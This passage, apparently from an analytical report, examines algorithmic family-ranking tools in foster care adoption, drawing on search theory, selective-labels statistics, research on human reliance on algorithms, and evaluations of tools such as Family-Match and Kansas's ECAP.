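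In principle, a caseworker can search in the best possible way by following a ranked list fixed before the first call and using what she learns only to decide when to stop, as *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains. This requires that learning about one family tells her nothing about the others. If three families in a row withdraw after hearing about a boy's violent outbursts, the fourth is probably less likely to accept than she thought, and she should rethink the rest of the list. The rule also assumes that she can go back to an earlier family, but that family may have taken another child in the meantime.

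The proof also assumes that Pandora knows the true odds. *Pandora with Inaccurate Priors* (2025) appears to be the first study of what happens when she doesn't, so there is little theory yet on how far a caseworker can trust a list built on bad estimates. A more basic problem with existing matching tools is that the rule requires both a value and a probability for each family, and a single match score doesn't separate them.

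### A simulation of better and worse lists

Slaugh and colleagues tested the effect of ranking in a computer simulation of the Pennsylvania exchange. The pool began with 1,000 families, and about 239 children and 282 families joined each year for five years. Each child had an age and some number of significant special needs. Each family had an age range, a maximum number of needs it would accept, and a weight for how much age mattered compared with needs.

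For each child, the program went down a ranked list and offered the child to one family at a time. Each family scored the child by combining age and needs according to its own weight and adding a random amount for attraction, and it accepted if the total was positive. The first family to accept adopted the child, and after ten refusals the child left without a family.

The program ranked families in three ways. The "critical attribute" rule used either age or special needs, whichever was the bigger obstacle for that child, and ignored the other. For a 14-year-old with two of the listed needs, it would rank by age. This rule represented a caseworker who searches the files by hand and has time to check only one thing. The "unknown weight" rule used both attributes and counted them equally. The "full information" rule used how much each family actually cared about each attribute.

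Full information raised the adoption rate by 4.0 to 11.3 percentage points over the critical attribute rule, depending on how many separate regions the state had and how unpredictable the families were. Equal weighting raised it by at most 3.9 points. Both rules reduced the average number of offers before a successful adoption, by 32% to 41% when attraction was fairly predictable and by 17% to 21% when it was less predictable.

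The equal-weighting result is probably a more realistic guide to what software can do, because a registration form can't show exactly how a family will weigh a child's age against the child's needs. It also fits the four-family example, since a moderately better order saved a lot of work but produced only a few more adoptions. The adoption rate could rise only because each child was limited to ten offers. Without that limit, the search would eventually reach a willing family, if there was one, in any order.

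The same limit makes caseworkers depend far more on the ranking when the pool is large. With 20 separate regions, each child had about 50 families to draw on, so ten offers could reach a fifth of them, compared with 1% of the 1,000 families in a single statewide pool. Merging the regions still raised the adoption rate by between 3.4 and 10.7 points, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a family who wants the child. With ten regions instead of 20 and full information, about 21 more children a year would find families.

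These gains come from a model with generous assumptions. It counts a family's yes as an adoption, leaves out interviews, visits and breakdowns, and assumes offers take no time. The researchers had no records of how families responded to particular children, so they estimated families' preferences from the outcomes of past children. They also tuned the model so that the critical attribute rule succeeded 64% of the time. That figure matches the average outcome score of real children in Pennsylvania, but the score gives partial credit for results such as guardianship, and only 41.4% of the children with known outcomes had a finalized adoption.

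Some of the extra matches might not survive an investigation. When attraction was fairly predictable, between 13.1% and 14.7% of adoptions under full information involved a child with more special needs than the family had said it would accept, compared with 5.8% to 6.8% under the critical attribute rule. The full information rule does well partly because it predicts when a family will go beyond its stated limits. That is worrying unless the family then gets training, which Slaugh and colleagues recommend offering more often.

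### Which errors an investigation can correct

When the software ranks an unsuitable family first, the caseworker has a good chance of finding out. She reads the home study, calls the family's own worker, learns that the couple's circumstances have changed, and moves on. The error wastes some days of her time, makes the child wait longer, and may disappoint a family that had begun to hope.

Repeated errors of this kind could make families choosier. In the model of Dierks and colleagues, a family considers a child only if the child's value to it exceeds what it could expect by waiting plus κ/p, where κ is now the family's own cost of an investigation and p is the chance that the match proves suitable. With a cost of 1, a fall in p from 0.5 to 0.25 raises κ/p from 2 to 4. If families are repeatedly directed to children who turn out not to suit them, some will stop considering the children they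 were least sure about.

The model leaves out the mistakes caseworkers make when they investigate. If an investigation approves 90% of suitable families but also 10% of unsuitable ones, a caseworker considering the same four families, whose chances of being suitable are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, approves someone with probability 0.82 in either order. In the best order, 15% of the families she approves are unsuitable, and in the reverse order 25% are. The weaker the families at the top of the list, the more often she will approve an unsuitable one, even if she investigates just as carefully.

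When the software ranks a good family near the bottom, the caseworker usually doesn't investigate that family, so she doesn't discover the mistake. Suppose nine families, each with a 0.2 chance of proving suitable, are ranked above one with a 0.9 chance. The caseworker reaches the tenth family only if the first nine all prove unsuitable, which happens 13% of the time. Otherwise she finds an acceptable family and closes the search, and the file shows no sign of the mistake. If she has time for only five investigations, she finds a suitable family 67% of the time. If the tenth family were ranked first, she would find one 96% of the time.

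The committee that reviews the match is no more able to notice a wrong order, because it sees only the families that somebody put forward. Florida's review of refused families does not help either, because a family that never heard about the child has not applied and so has not been refused.

A family ranked too low can still be considered if the families above it all fall through or a colleague happens to know it. It may also hear about the child and apply, which any qualified family in Florida can do, according to Dierks and colleagues. Family-driven search gives a low-ranked family its best chance, because caseworkers consider any family that answers the announcement, wherever the software would have ranked it. That protection weakens if a caseworker with 200 replies uses match scores to decide whose home study to read first.

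### Families nobody tried leave no data

An agency that uses past matches to improve its list has investigation results only for the families that caseworkers investigated, and the list helped decide which families those were. Statisticians and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that whether an outcome is recorded depends on an earlier decision. Medicine has long had a version of this problem, because doctors learn for certain who has a disease only among the patients they send for a definitive test.

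Child protection has the same problem at an earlier stage. When a hotline worker decides not to pass on a report of abuse, the agency does not learn what an investigation would have found. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reproduces this gap in its simulations. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists child welfare assessment, hiring and student placement among the fields where researchers have encountered the problem.

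Retraining the software can repeat an error. Suppose an agency has 100 families with parenting experience and 100 without, and 40% of each group would be suitable for the children the agency needs to place. The software wrongly ranks the inexperienced families low on every list. Caseworkers investigate 80 experienced families and find 32 suitable, but they investigate only five inexperienced families and find two suitable.

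If the agency then trains a new model that counts every family without a match as a failure, including those nobody tried, the model will estimate a success rate of 32% for experienced families and 2% for inexperienced ones, and the data will appear to confirm the original error. Leaving out the families nobody tried is better, and here it gives a rate of 40% for both groups. But the rate for inexperienced families is based on only five of them. If 40% of such families are suitable, there is about an 8% chance that all five would have failed, and the model would then have estimated a success rate of zero. The five may also be unusual, since a caseworker who went that far down the list presumably had a reason.

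When caseworkers follow the list more closely, the agency learns nothing about a larger group of families. A common correction for missing cases gives extra weight to the recorded cases that most resemble them, but this can't work if no recorded cases are similar. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail when past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, even if the data include everything relevant about each case.

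Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether the current list is any good. If half of an agency's top-ranked families pass the investigation, the agency still needs the pass rate of families in thirtieth place to know whether the order is right, and it has almost no data on them. The Pennsylvania exchange's new records of match attempts should show which recommendations failed, but not which families the exchange should have recommended instead.

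Differences between caseworkers can provide some of the missing evidence. If one worker avoids inexperienced families and another doesn't, and chance largely decides which of them gets a case, the agency can learn something from the second worker's results about the families the first one passed over. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops a statistical method from this idea. A statewide tool could make the method less effective, because workers who all start at the top of the same list will tend to leave out the same families. The agency would then have to gather the missing evidence deliberately, for example by trying some lower-ranked families.

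The agency can get some of this evidence just by recording overrides. When a caseworker skips to the fourteenth family on the list and the match succeeds, the agency learns that a family ranked low was a good match, which it would not have learned if she had followed the list. One success does not prove that the software was wrong about families of that kind, because she may have known something about this one that was not on any form. If she also recorded her reason, the agency could tell whether the software gave a factor the wrong weight or lacked a fact that she knew.

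## When a caseworker should follow the list and when to depart from it

A caseworker who skips to the fourteenth family on the list may know something important about the first thirteen, or she may just dislike their profiles. Researchers cannot tell which from one match, so those who study how people use software advice look at many decisions and count how often people follow the advice when it is wrong and how often they reject it when it is right.

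Suppose a caseworker writes down her first choice before she opens the list. Her over-reliance rate is how often she switches to the list's family when she was right and the list was wrong. Her under-reliance rate is how often she keeps her own choice when the list was right and she was wrong. Ideally both rates are zero. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares the first decision, the advice and the final decision in the same way.

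### Why a 90% agreement rate reveals neither error

Agencies can most easily measure how often caseworkers end up choosing the family at the top of the list. Three caseworkers who each do so in 90 of 100 searches can still be using the list in completely different ways. This example assumes that whenever a caseworker's first choice differs from the top-ranked family, one of the two is the right choice.

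| | Ruth | Dana | Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice already matched the list | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| List right, caseworker wrong | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| …and she switched | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Caseworker right, list wrong | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| …and she switched | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Final agreement with the list | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Under-reliance rate | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Over-reliance rate | 0% | 50% | 100% |

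Ruth never took the software's advice. Dana took all of the good advice and half of the bad, while Joan took two-thirds of the good and all of the bad. These rates exclude searches in which the caseworker's first choice already matched the list. In some of those, the caseworker and the software may both have been wrong, for instance because they relied on the same false "fire starter" label.

Agreement can also make people more confident in a mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from more than one AI system. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to correct a wrong answer overall, but 64.5% when one system agreed with the team's wrong answer.

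*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) says a person over-relies on advice if, when she and the software disagree, she follows it more often than a perfectly rational person with the same information would. The paper objects to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be correct, so a caseworker who follows the list to the family with the best odds has not over-relied just because the match fails. It also distinguishes between the harm of following advice too often or too rarely and the harm of following it in the wrong cases.

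Dana's 50 disagreements with the list show why the second kind of harm matters. The list was right in 30 of them and Dana was right in 20. A caseworker who could always tell which was right would follow the list 30 times and override it 20 times. If she chose which 30 to follow at random, she would be right in only 26 of the 50 on average, compared with 30 if she always followed the list. An agency that sets a target for overrides could therefore hit the ideal number and still do worse than if it had banned overrides.

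### Testing whether the list changes decisions

Adoption agencies can rarely calculate these rates, because they don't learn how the families they turned down would have done. They can still test whether the list influences caseworkers by varying the advice for comparable cases and seeing whether the decisions change.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether displayed scores influenced admissions decisions at a selective US university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well but gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. Chance decided which model's score the admissions officers saw. Applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often, mostly because the officers' decisions and the models' scores were based on the same applications. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed,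 showing the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, from about 4.0%, with a standard error of 0.33. The estimate is compatible with no effect, but also with an increase of about one point, which would not be trivial at such a low admission rate.

An agency could copy this design with two equally defensible sets of weights and randomly choose which ranking a caseworker sees. It would then not rank any family by a method it knew to be worse.

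Advice had much more influence on the bail judges in Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. The judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others, and in marginal cases a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that following a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for a mistake. A caseworker might have a similar motive to follow the list every time, even if she doesn't believe in it, since a failed match is easier to defend if the family was at the top.

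Tests like these need careful design. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows that even a randomized experiment can underestimate the effect of advice, depending on how it assigns cases to judges.

### When a new fact should change the order

Suppose the software gives family A a 0.5 chance of proving suitable for a boy and family B a 0.4 chance. Both would be equally good for him, and both would take equally long to investigate. The caseworker then learns something about family A, say that the couple recently withdrew from another match. From experience she thinks this is true of 20% of the families who succeed and 50% of those who fail. By Bayes' rule, A's chance becomes

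(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.29

and she should call family B first.

The larger the gap between two families' chances, the stronger a fact must be to change their order. If the software had given family A a 0.8 chance, the same fact would have lowered it to 0.62, and A would still come first. In the original example, a weaker fact, found in 40% of successes and 50% of failures, would lower A's chance only to 0.44, and A would again stay first.

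The calculation is also correct only if the software has not already counted the fact. If it has, family A's 0.5 already includes the bad news, and the software would have given A a 0.71 chance without that news. A caseworker who counted the news again would move family B to the top and cut the chance that her first investigation succeeds from 0.5 to 0.4.

Partial overlap between what the caseworker knows and what the software uses is probably more common. A couple's worry about aggression, which the caseworker reads about in a home study, may be the reason they answered "will consider" about fighting on the form the software uses. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes people who treat a machine's advice as independent of what they already know. When there is little overlap, the advice helps them. With moderate overlap, the advice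 makes their decisions worse than they would have been without it, unless the software is good enough to make up for the double counting. With high overlap, the best decisions come from either the person or the software deciding alone.

This gives a caseworker a reason to treat what she hears on the phone differently from what she reads in the file, because the software didn't have the phone call but may have used much of the file. In Pennsylvania she can check which parts it used, since the rebuilt spreadsheet lists every attribute it compared, but with a proprietary score she may have to guess.

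People are not naturally good at judging when to depart from an algorithm. In the experiments in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, giving it the same weight each time, whether or not they knew anything it lacked. This increased their errors by 20% to 61%. Telling them which facts the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%, and getting them to depart from it only on the basis of their private information reduced errors by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends, on theoretical grounds, that organizations ask people how far to adjust the algorithm's forecast for facts it has not used, rather than ask for their own forecast. A caseworker following this advice would start from the list's order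 and ask what she knows, beyond the facts the software used, that could move a family up or down.

She will have to do this roughly, since a Pennsylvania score of 90% describes how well two forms agree, not the chance of success. She must also guess how common a fact is among successes and failures, and she may overrate what she knows. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information.

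When a caseworker has only a vague doubt about the first family, a short phone call is better than skipping them. In the example, if she checks for the withdrawal before choosing whom to investigate, she finds it 35% of the time and turns to family B. When she doesn't find it, family A's chance rises to 62%. The check raises her overall chance of success with one investigation from 50% to 54%.

### When another caseworker already wants the family

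Some information about a family counts both for and against it. If another child's caseworker is already investigating a family, the family may not be available, but that caseworker's interest suggests it is a good one. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) studies this problem in hiring, and its model carries over to adoption fairly easily.

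An employer picks one candidate from an imperfect ranking. She can't see how good the candidates really are, but she knows whether each is free or busy, meaning already employed. Better candidates are more likely to be busy. A busy candidate may turn the job down, so picking one divides that person's value by a penalty γ. The employer can't go back and choose someone else.

In the main version of the model, one candidate is worth v₁ and all the others are worth a smaller amount, v₂. The best choice is then always the highest-ranked free candidate or the highest-ranked busy one. To choose between them, the employer calculates

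r = [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)] ÷ [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)]

R = r × (v₁/γ − v₂) ÷ (v₁ − v₂/γ)

where p₁ is the probability that the outstanding candidate is free and p₂ is the probability for each of the others. A high r means that being busy is a strong sign of quality. If R is above 1, she should prefer busy candidates, and otherwise free ones. But she should look for her preferred kind only near the top of the list, as far as the last place j where

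P₁ ÷ Pⱼ ≤ R (or 1/R, if she prefers free candidates)

Here Pⱼ is the probability that the ranking puts the outstanding candidate in place j. If the caseworker finds nobody of the preferred kind in that window, she takes the top candidate. The rule is exact when the other candidates are worth nothing. Otherwise it is approximate, but the error is small if the ranking is fairly accurate.

In an adoption case, suppose the outstanding family is free with probability 1/3, each of the others is free with probability 2/3, and only the outstanding family would suit the child. Then r is 4. If being busy halves a family's value, R is 2. The software ranks the outstanding family first 40% of the time, second 25% and third 15%. Since 40 ÷ 25 is 1.6 and 40 ÷ 15 is 2.7, the window covers two places. When the first family is free and the second is busy, the caseworker should choose the second.

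A more accurate ranking always benefits the person choosing, but it can leave others worse off. Suppose being busy divides a family's value by eight, so that R is 0.5 and the caseworker prefers a free family, again within the first two places. She picks a busy family in 18.3% of searches and the top-ranked family in 71.7%. If better software puts the outstanding family first 45% of the time and second 24%, she picks a busy family in 18.8% of searches and the top-ranked family in 70.4%, because the top family is busy more often and she passes it over more often. If the software improves further, putting the outstanding family first 60% of the time and second 20%, she should always take the top family, and 53% of the families she picks are busy.

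Donahue and colleagues prove that when people who prefer free candidates get a more accurate ranking, they choose busy candidates more often. In adoption, caseworkers would call families with no other child in prospect less often, and might take a family that another child's caseworker was already investigating. The example also shows that caseworkers may choose the top family less often after the list improves, which is a second reason to distrust agreement rates.

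A caseworker usually has more freedom than the employer in the model, because she can ask whether a family is still available and try another if it isn't. The model fits best when she has time for only one serious attempt.

### How much to trust the caseworker's judgment

One reason to follow the list is that caseworkers' attachments and preferences may get in the way of a placement. Pennsylvania's managers told Slaugh and colleagues they believed that caseworkers sometimes held out for a "perfect" family. In the 2011 survey, 53% of caseworkers agreed that they knew of colleagues who struggled to make placement decisions because they were emotionally attached to the children, and 37% disagreed. As described earlier, even more knew of colleagues whose personal preferences affected how they saw families. These answers don't measure how common such problems are, because many caseworkers could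 have had the same colleague in mind. But holding out is risky because children's predicted outcomes worsen with age. In the exchange's records, each extra year of age at registration lowered a child's predicted outcome by 0.034 at age eight and by 0.087 at sixteen, on the managers' scale from 0 to 1.

Bail courts provide stronger evidence that overrides often do harm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, which let the researchers estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm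 when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, though they overrode it about as often as their colleagues and in similar cases. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Similarly, a caseworker whose last placement broke down might turn against families that resemble that one. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, treats this explanation of the better judges' success as suggestive because the sample included only 62 judges.

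These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to adoption. The bail algorithm predicted what the law told judges to consider, whereas many match scores only compare families' preferences with children's needs. A judge decides from a file and a brief hearing, while a caseworker can spend weeks getting to know a family. She therefore has more chance than a judge to learn something the software lacks, and less reason to trust the software.

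*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) found signs of such knowledge among advisers at Georgia State University, who used an early-warning system to help students stay enrolled. The researchers tested whether the advisers' actions were still related to students' later results after accounting for the facts available to an algorithm. By this test, about two thirds of the actions were plausibly based on expert knowledge of the student. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles, personal circumstances and career goals. Schechtman and colleagues stress that the test can't prove expertise, because the data don't show what would have happened if the advisers had acted differently. The program raised graduation rates at Georgia State, but none of the other ten institutions in the trial saw a significant benefit. In child protection too, hotline workers in Allegheny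 County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, a finding that Lee and colleagues cite in favor of professional judgment.

There is little evidence about which choices in foster care lead to better outcomes. Foundations' *Matching in foster care*, a systematic review focused on the UK, could not draw strong conclusions about how matching decisions affect children, but it found that people often made these decisions in a rush or a crisis.

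On present evidence, a caseworker has good reason to depart from the list when she knows a specific fact that the software lacks or has recorded wrongly, and that fact outweighs the gap between the families. If she only has a general feeling that a family is wrong, she should make a phone call to learn more. If she knows nothing beyond the form, she should usually follow the list, provided the agency has some evidence that the list predicts good matches.

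*Matching Design with Sufficiency and Applications to Child Welfare* (Highsmith, 2024) proposes a way to use software without overruling caseworkers. Highsmith argues that caseworkers' preferences often contain information that an algorithm can't easily capture, though some caseworkers are biased or mistaken. In his system for temporary foster placement, each caseworker sorts the available homes into preferred, less preferred and unacceptable. The agency separately ranks the homes for each child, for example by how likely the placement is to last.

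Suppose one caseworker is placing a boy and another is placing a girl. Each considers homes X and Y equally good, but the software predicts that the boy would stay longer in Y and the girl in X. Under the usual practice, the boy's caseworker might choose first and take X, leaving Y for the girl. Highsmith's method would place the boy in Y and the girl in X, which helps both children and goes against neither caseworker's judgment. The method can't make a swap that a caseworker objects to, so it can't correct a caseworker's bias against a home she has ruled out. A caseworker can also sometimes get a better result by misreporting her preferences, although Highsmith proves that the opportunities to do so are not obvious. So far he has tested the method only on simulated children, homes and caseworkers.

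## What happened where agencies used matching tools

Caseworkers in several states have used matching software to look for families for children in care. Evaluators counted adoptions, measured how long placements lasted or asked caseworkers what they thought. All of these results can change for reasons unrelated to the order of the list, so it matters whether anyone observed caseworkers following that order.

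### Pennsylvania's caseworkers doubted the matches

In spring 2011, Slaugh and colleagues, with a manager at the Pennsylvania exchange, surveyed the caseworkers of all children active on the exchange. Some worked for counties, and others were nonprofit recruiters who help counties find families for hard-to-place children. Only 32% agreed that the exchange did a good job of recommending the most suitable families through its electronic matches, and nobody strongly agreed.

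On another question, 65% of respondents said the exchange was never or rarely the first source of families for children who were successfully placed. (It isn't entirely clear from the paper whether they meant the whole exchange or only part of its service.) This reflects less badly on the exchange than it seems to, because caseworkers turn to it only after a local search has run into difficulty, and respondents may also have been thinking of the many children who find a family before that point.

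The 32% is harder to explain this way. More than 60% of respondents agreed that the data on families were helpful for screening, and more than 60% agreed that the data on children were accurate. Respondents apparently trusted the forms more than the recommendations the software produced from them.

If the recommendations were as bad as caseworkers thought, ignoring them was sensible and not under-reliance. But the survey asked for opinions, and a caseworker who thinks little of the list may still call the first family on it because that is the quickest way to start a search.

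The exchange's outcome records don't show how caseworkers used the lists either. They include 627 finalized adoptions but not the result of each recommendation, so nobody knows how many of the adoptive families came from the lists.

### Family-Match in Virginia, Georgia and Florida

Ho and Burke reported in November 2023 that Virginia and Georgia had both dropped Family-Match after trials that produced only one or two adoptions a year. Tennessee cancelled a pilot before it began because of technical problems. Florida agencies were more positive and said the tool helped them reach a broader pool of prospective parents. That benefit comes from the database and does not depend on how the software ranks the families.

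Social workers in all three trial states complained that the tool often led them to unwilling families. This complaint has more to do with the ranking, since a caseworker who follows the order wastes calls if the families near the top tend to refuse. But Ho and Burke don't say how many calls or refusals there were, and families whom caseworkers pick for themselves refuse too, so these reports don't show whether the list did worse than the caseworkers would have done without it.

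One critic was Connie Going, a Florida social worker whose own adoption story inspired Family-Match, according to its founder, Thea Ramirez. In the Taipei Times version of the news story, Going says the algorithm gives waiting parents false hope and makes her job harder. Ramirez declined an interview but wrote in an email that the tool was "helpful to users actively using it".

Her reply is self-interested, but how actively an agency uses the tool does seem to matter a lot. Dierks and colleagues studied a platform in Florida that they do not name. It is almost certainly Family-Match, because it was free to Florida agencies, it gave each family a compatibility percentage from a proprietary algorithm, and the paper links to an Adoption-Share post praising it. Most agencies used the platform to supplement their email announcements, registering only some of their children and not requiring families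 to register. Among the children these agencies were trying to place, about 3% found an adoptive family through the platform. At the one agency that registered every child, 44% did.

All of these agencies had access to the same software, so the gap probably has more to do with how they used it than with how it ranked families. One or two adoptions a year in Virginia or Georgia could mean that the ranking was poor, that the state entered few children, or that few families had filled in the questionnaire. Without the numbers of children and families, the adoption count is weak evidence that the ranking was poor.

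The developer's own figures are weak evidence that Family-Match works. The Family-Match website reports placement stability 60% better than the national average and 30% fewer disruptions with the second version of the platform. Heather Setrakian and Gian Gonzaga, a married couple who worked on the algorithm, did the analysis, and Gonzaga also joined Adoption-Share's board. The national average is a poor comparison because the children whom caseworkers enter and the families who sign up may differ from those in the rest of the country. The website also reports that the number of prospective families in one state grew from 720 in 2022 to 3,091 in 2023. A larger pool gives caseworkers more choice, but the growth doesn't show whether the tool ranked the best families at the top.

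Georgia signed a new agreement to use Family-Match in July 2023. Ho and Burke describe lobbying in the months before, but no new results. Ramirez met a member of the governor's staff and asked for $250,000 at a statehouse hearing. Adoption-Share now lets the state use the tool for free. In Florida, a charity paid for the tool until October 2022, and the state awarded Adoption-Share a $350,000 contract a year later. The Florida Department of Health also hired the organization to build an algorithm for children with the most severe medical needs and disabilities. The agency that registered every child was apparently still using its platform when Dierks and colleagues revised their paper in 2026.

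### The agency that registered every child

This agency runs child welfare services in one of Florida's 20 circuits. Its leaders were frustrated by how hard it was to find adoptive families by email, so in July 2018 they switched to caseworker-driven search and required caseworkers to use the platform for every child who needed a search. Dierks and colleagues followed 335 of these children and compared them with 9,544 Florida children in federal records who also needed a search.

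They could not simply compare the two adoption rates, because the children differed. For example, 23% of the agency's children were Black, compared with 36% statewide, and Black children in Florida waited longer. The researchers therefore used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying how long something takes to happen. For a child who is still waiting at time t, the model gives the rate at which adoptions occur:

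h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate that all children share, each x is a fact about the child, and each β determines how much that fact raises or lowers the rate. The facts were sex, race, ethnicity, disability, age and the year of the court order that ended the parents' rights. In the statewide records, being Black lowered the adoption rate by 33%, being Hispanic by 25% and having a disability by 11%. The rate for a 12-year-old was less than half the rate for a six-year-old.

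The researchers then used the statewide model to predict how many of the agency's 335 children would have found families under Florida's usual methods. They had to allow for the time some children had already waited before a caseworker registered them. If F(t) is the predicted chance of adoption within t years of the court order, and the platform could not have led to a final adoption before time d, the child's chance from then on is

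(F(t) − F(d)) ÷ (1 − F(d))

A child with Florida's average chances has a 16.1% chance of adoption within one year and a 38.0% chance within two. If the platform could first have produced an adoption after one year, the relevant figure is the chance of adoption in the second year for a child not adopted in the first, which is (0.380 − 0.161) ÷ (1 − 0.161), or 26%. Adding up these chances for all 335 children gives the expected number of adoptions.

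| Time since the search began to count | Expected adoptions | Actual adoptions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 95.3 | 138 | +44.8% |
| Three years | 111.8 | 162 | +44.9% |

Of the 138 adoptions within two years, 15 came through other channels, such as word of mouth or photo listings. Dierks and colleagues count them because such lucky matches also happen elsewhere in Florida and are included in the benchmark.

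They also added the agency's children to the statewide records and estimated the agency's effect directly. At any given moment, its children had a 54% higher adoption rate than similar children elsewhere. The total number of adoptions would rise by a smaller percentage. If 38% of children would normally find a family within two years, a rate 54% higher throughout would raise the share to 52%.

These estimates are probably too low, for two reasons. The statewide group used for comparison includes the agency's own 335 children, without labeling them. It also includes some children for whom a family had already been found by the time of the court order, which makes Florida's usual methods look faster than they are.

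The average also hides a large change over time. A separate analysis compared the agency's adoption rate with the rest of the state's in each federal fiscal year:

| Fiscal year | Agency's adoption rate compared with the rest of Florida |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 33% lower (not statistically significant) |
| 2020 | 21% higher (not statistically significant) |
| 2021 | 188% higher |

Dierks and colleagues suggest that staff needed time to learn the system, and adoptions take a long time in any case. But the large gap in 2021 came more from a decline elsewhere than from improvement at the agency. When the analysis leaves out the year of the court order, the agency's adoption rate in 2021 was 40% above the 2019 rate in the rest of Florida, where the rate had fallen to 45% of its 2019 level.

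The agency may still deserve credit for this, since keeping adoptions going through the pandemic would be an achievement. However, it could also have had fewer staff shortages or faster courts than other circuits.

The state's annual reports are a useful check because they cover the years before the switch. They give the percentage of children legally free for adoption on 1 July whose adoption was final by the following 30 June. In the four years before the switch, the circuit's average was 3% above the state's, and it ranked about ninth among the 19 areas in the reports. From mid-2019 to mid-2024, its average was 15% above the state's, and its average rank rose to between fifth and sixth.

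These reports make it less likely that the agency was always better than the rest of Florida, and unlikely that it switched after an unusually bad spell and would have recovered anyway. But the improvement is much smaller than in the main analysis, partly because over half the children in these figures already had a likely path to adoption, usually with relatives or foster parents. On average, four or five areas still did better than the agency, and none of them used the platform as their main method.

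### Why the ranking can't take the credit

The agency introduced the ranking at the same time as several other changes. It stopped sending email announcements, gave caseworkers a searchable database and required them to use it. Approved families also received postcards inviting them to register and fill in a questionnaire. Any of these changes might have led to more adoptions, and the federal records don't show whether the other circuits used ranking tools of their own.

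The federal records also don't identify a child's circuit, so Dierks and colleagues could not compare the change at this agency with the change at each of the others. That comparison would have removed the effect of any lasting differences between the agencies. They warn that the pandemic may have affected circuits differently and that the agency's children may have differed in ways the model did not include. They conclude that the data are not enough to attribute the improvement to the change in search method alone. It is even harder to attribute it to the ranking, which is only one part of that method.

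The agency required all caseworkers to use the platform, which mostly rules out the objection that only the best ones used it. But the requirement itself might explain some of the results. Dierks and colleagues suggest that the platform may have helped caseworkers persist with children who are hard to place. They cite a study from 2000 of the children who had waited longest in New York, which found that caseworkers were pessimistic about these children's chances and neglected the available search tools. If the main problem is that caseworkers give up, a list could help by giving them another family to call, even if the families were in random order.

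An experiment with over 1,000 children also suggests that more intensive searching can raise adoption rates a great deal. Children who had a skilled recruiter from the program Wendy's Wonderful Kids were 1.7 times as likely to have an adoptive placement as those in the control group. Recruiters do far more than choose an order in which to call families, so the result can't be compared directly with Florida's.

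To isolate the effect of the ranking, an agency could give every caseworker the same database and show families in ranked order for some children and in random order for others. If the children with ranked lists were adopted more often, the order would be the likely cause. None of the evaluations described here made this comparison.

Most of the Florida users who answered a 2023 survey were satisfied with the platform. Of the state's 73 active users, 51 responded. Most were caseworkers, and about 30% had been in their current role for at least five years, so many of them knew other ways of searching. About 33% were very satisfied and 31% somewhat satisfied, while 9% were somewhat dissatisfied and 5% very dissatisfied. Even if none of the 22 users who did not respond were satisfied, about 45% of active users would have been.

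However, a survey of active users leaves out anyone who tried the platform and gave up on it. The question was also about the platform as a whole, which a caseworker might like because it spares her from answering 200 emails. Pennsylvania's survey questions were more directly about the quality of the recommendations, so comparing the two results can't show that caseworkers trusted Florida's ranking more.

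### Kansas measured how long placements lasted

KCUR's *Online Tool Helps Match Foster Children, Families* (2014) reports on a test of ECAP, the Kansas tool, by Terry Moore and Tom McDonald of the University of Kansas. They found that placements became 23% more stable and that children joined a family two months sooner. TFI Family Services, which was still developing the tool, had asked them to test it. TFI and the university's business center later formed a company to sell licenses to agencies across the country.

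The article does not explain what the researchers compared. If 60% of placements had lasted a year before, a 23% increase could mean that 74% did afterward, or 83% if the increase was in percentage points. The two-month reduction is also unclear, because the article calls ECAP a tool for matching children with adoptive families, but TFI also handled foster placements. Saving two months would be a modest gain in an adoption search but a very large one for a child who needs a foster home the same day.

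The comparison group matters even more. If the researchers compared placements before and after the agency introduced ECAP, any other change in those years could have affected the result. If they compared workers who used the tool with workers who didn't, the users may have been more organized or had easier cases.

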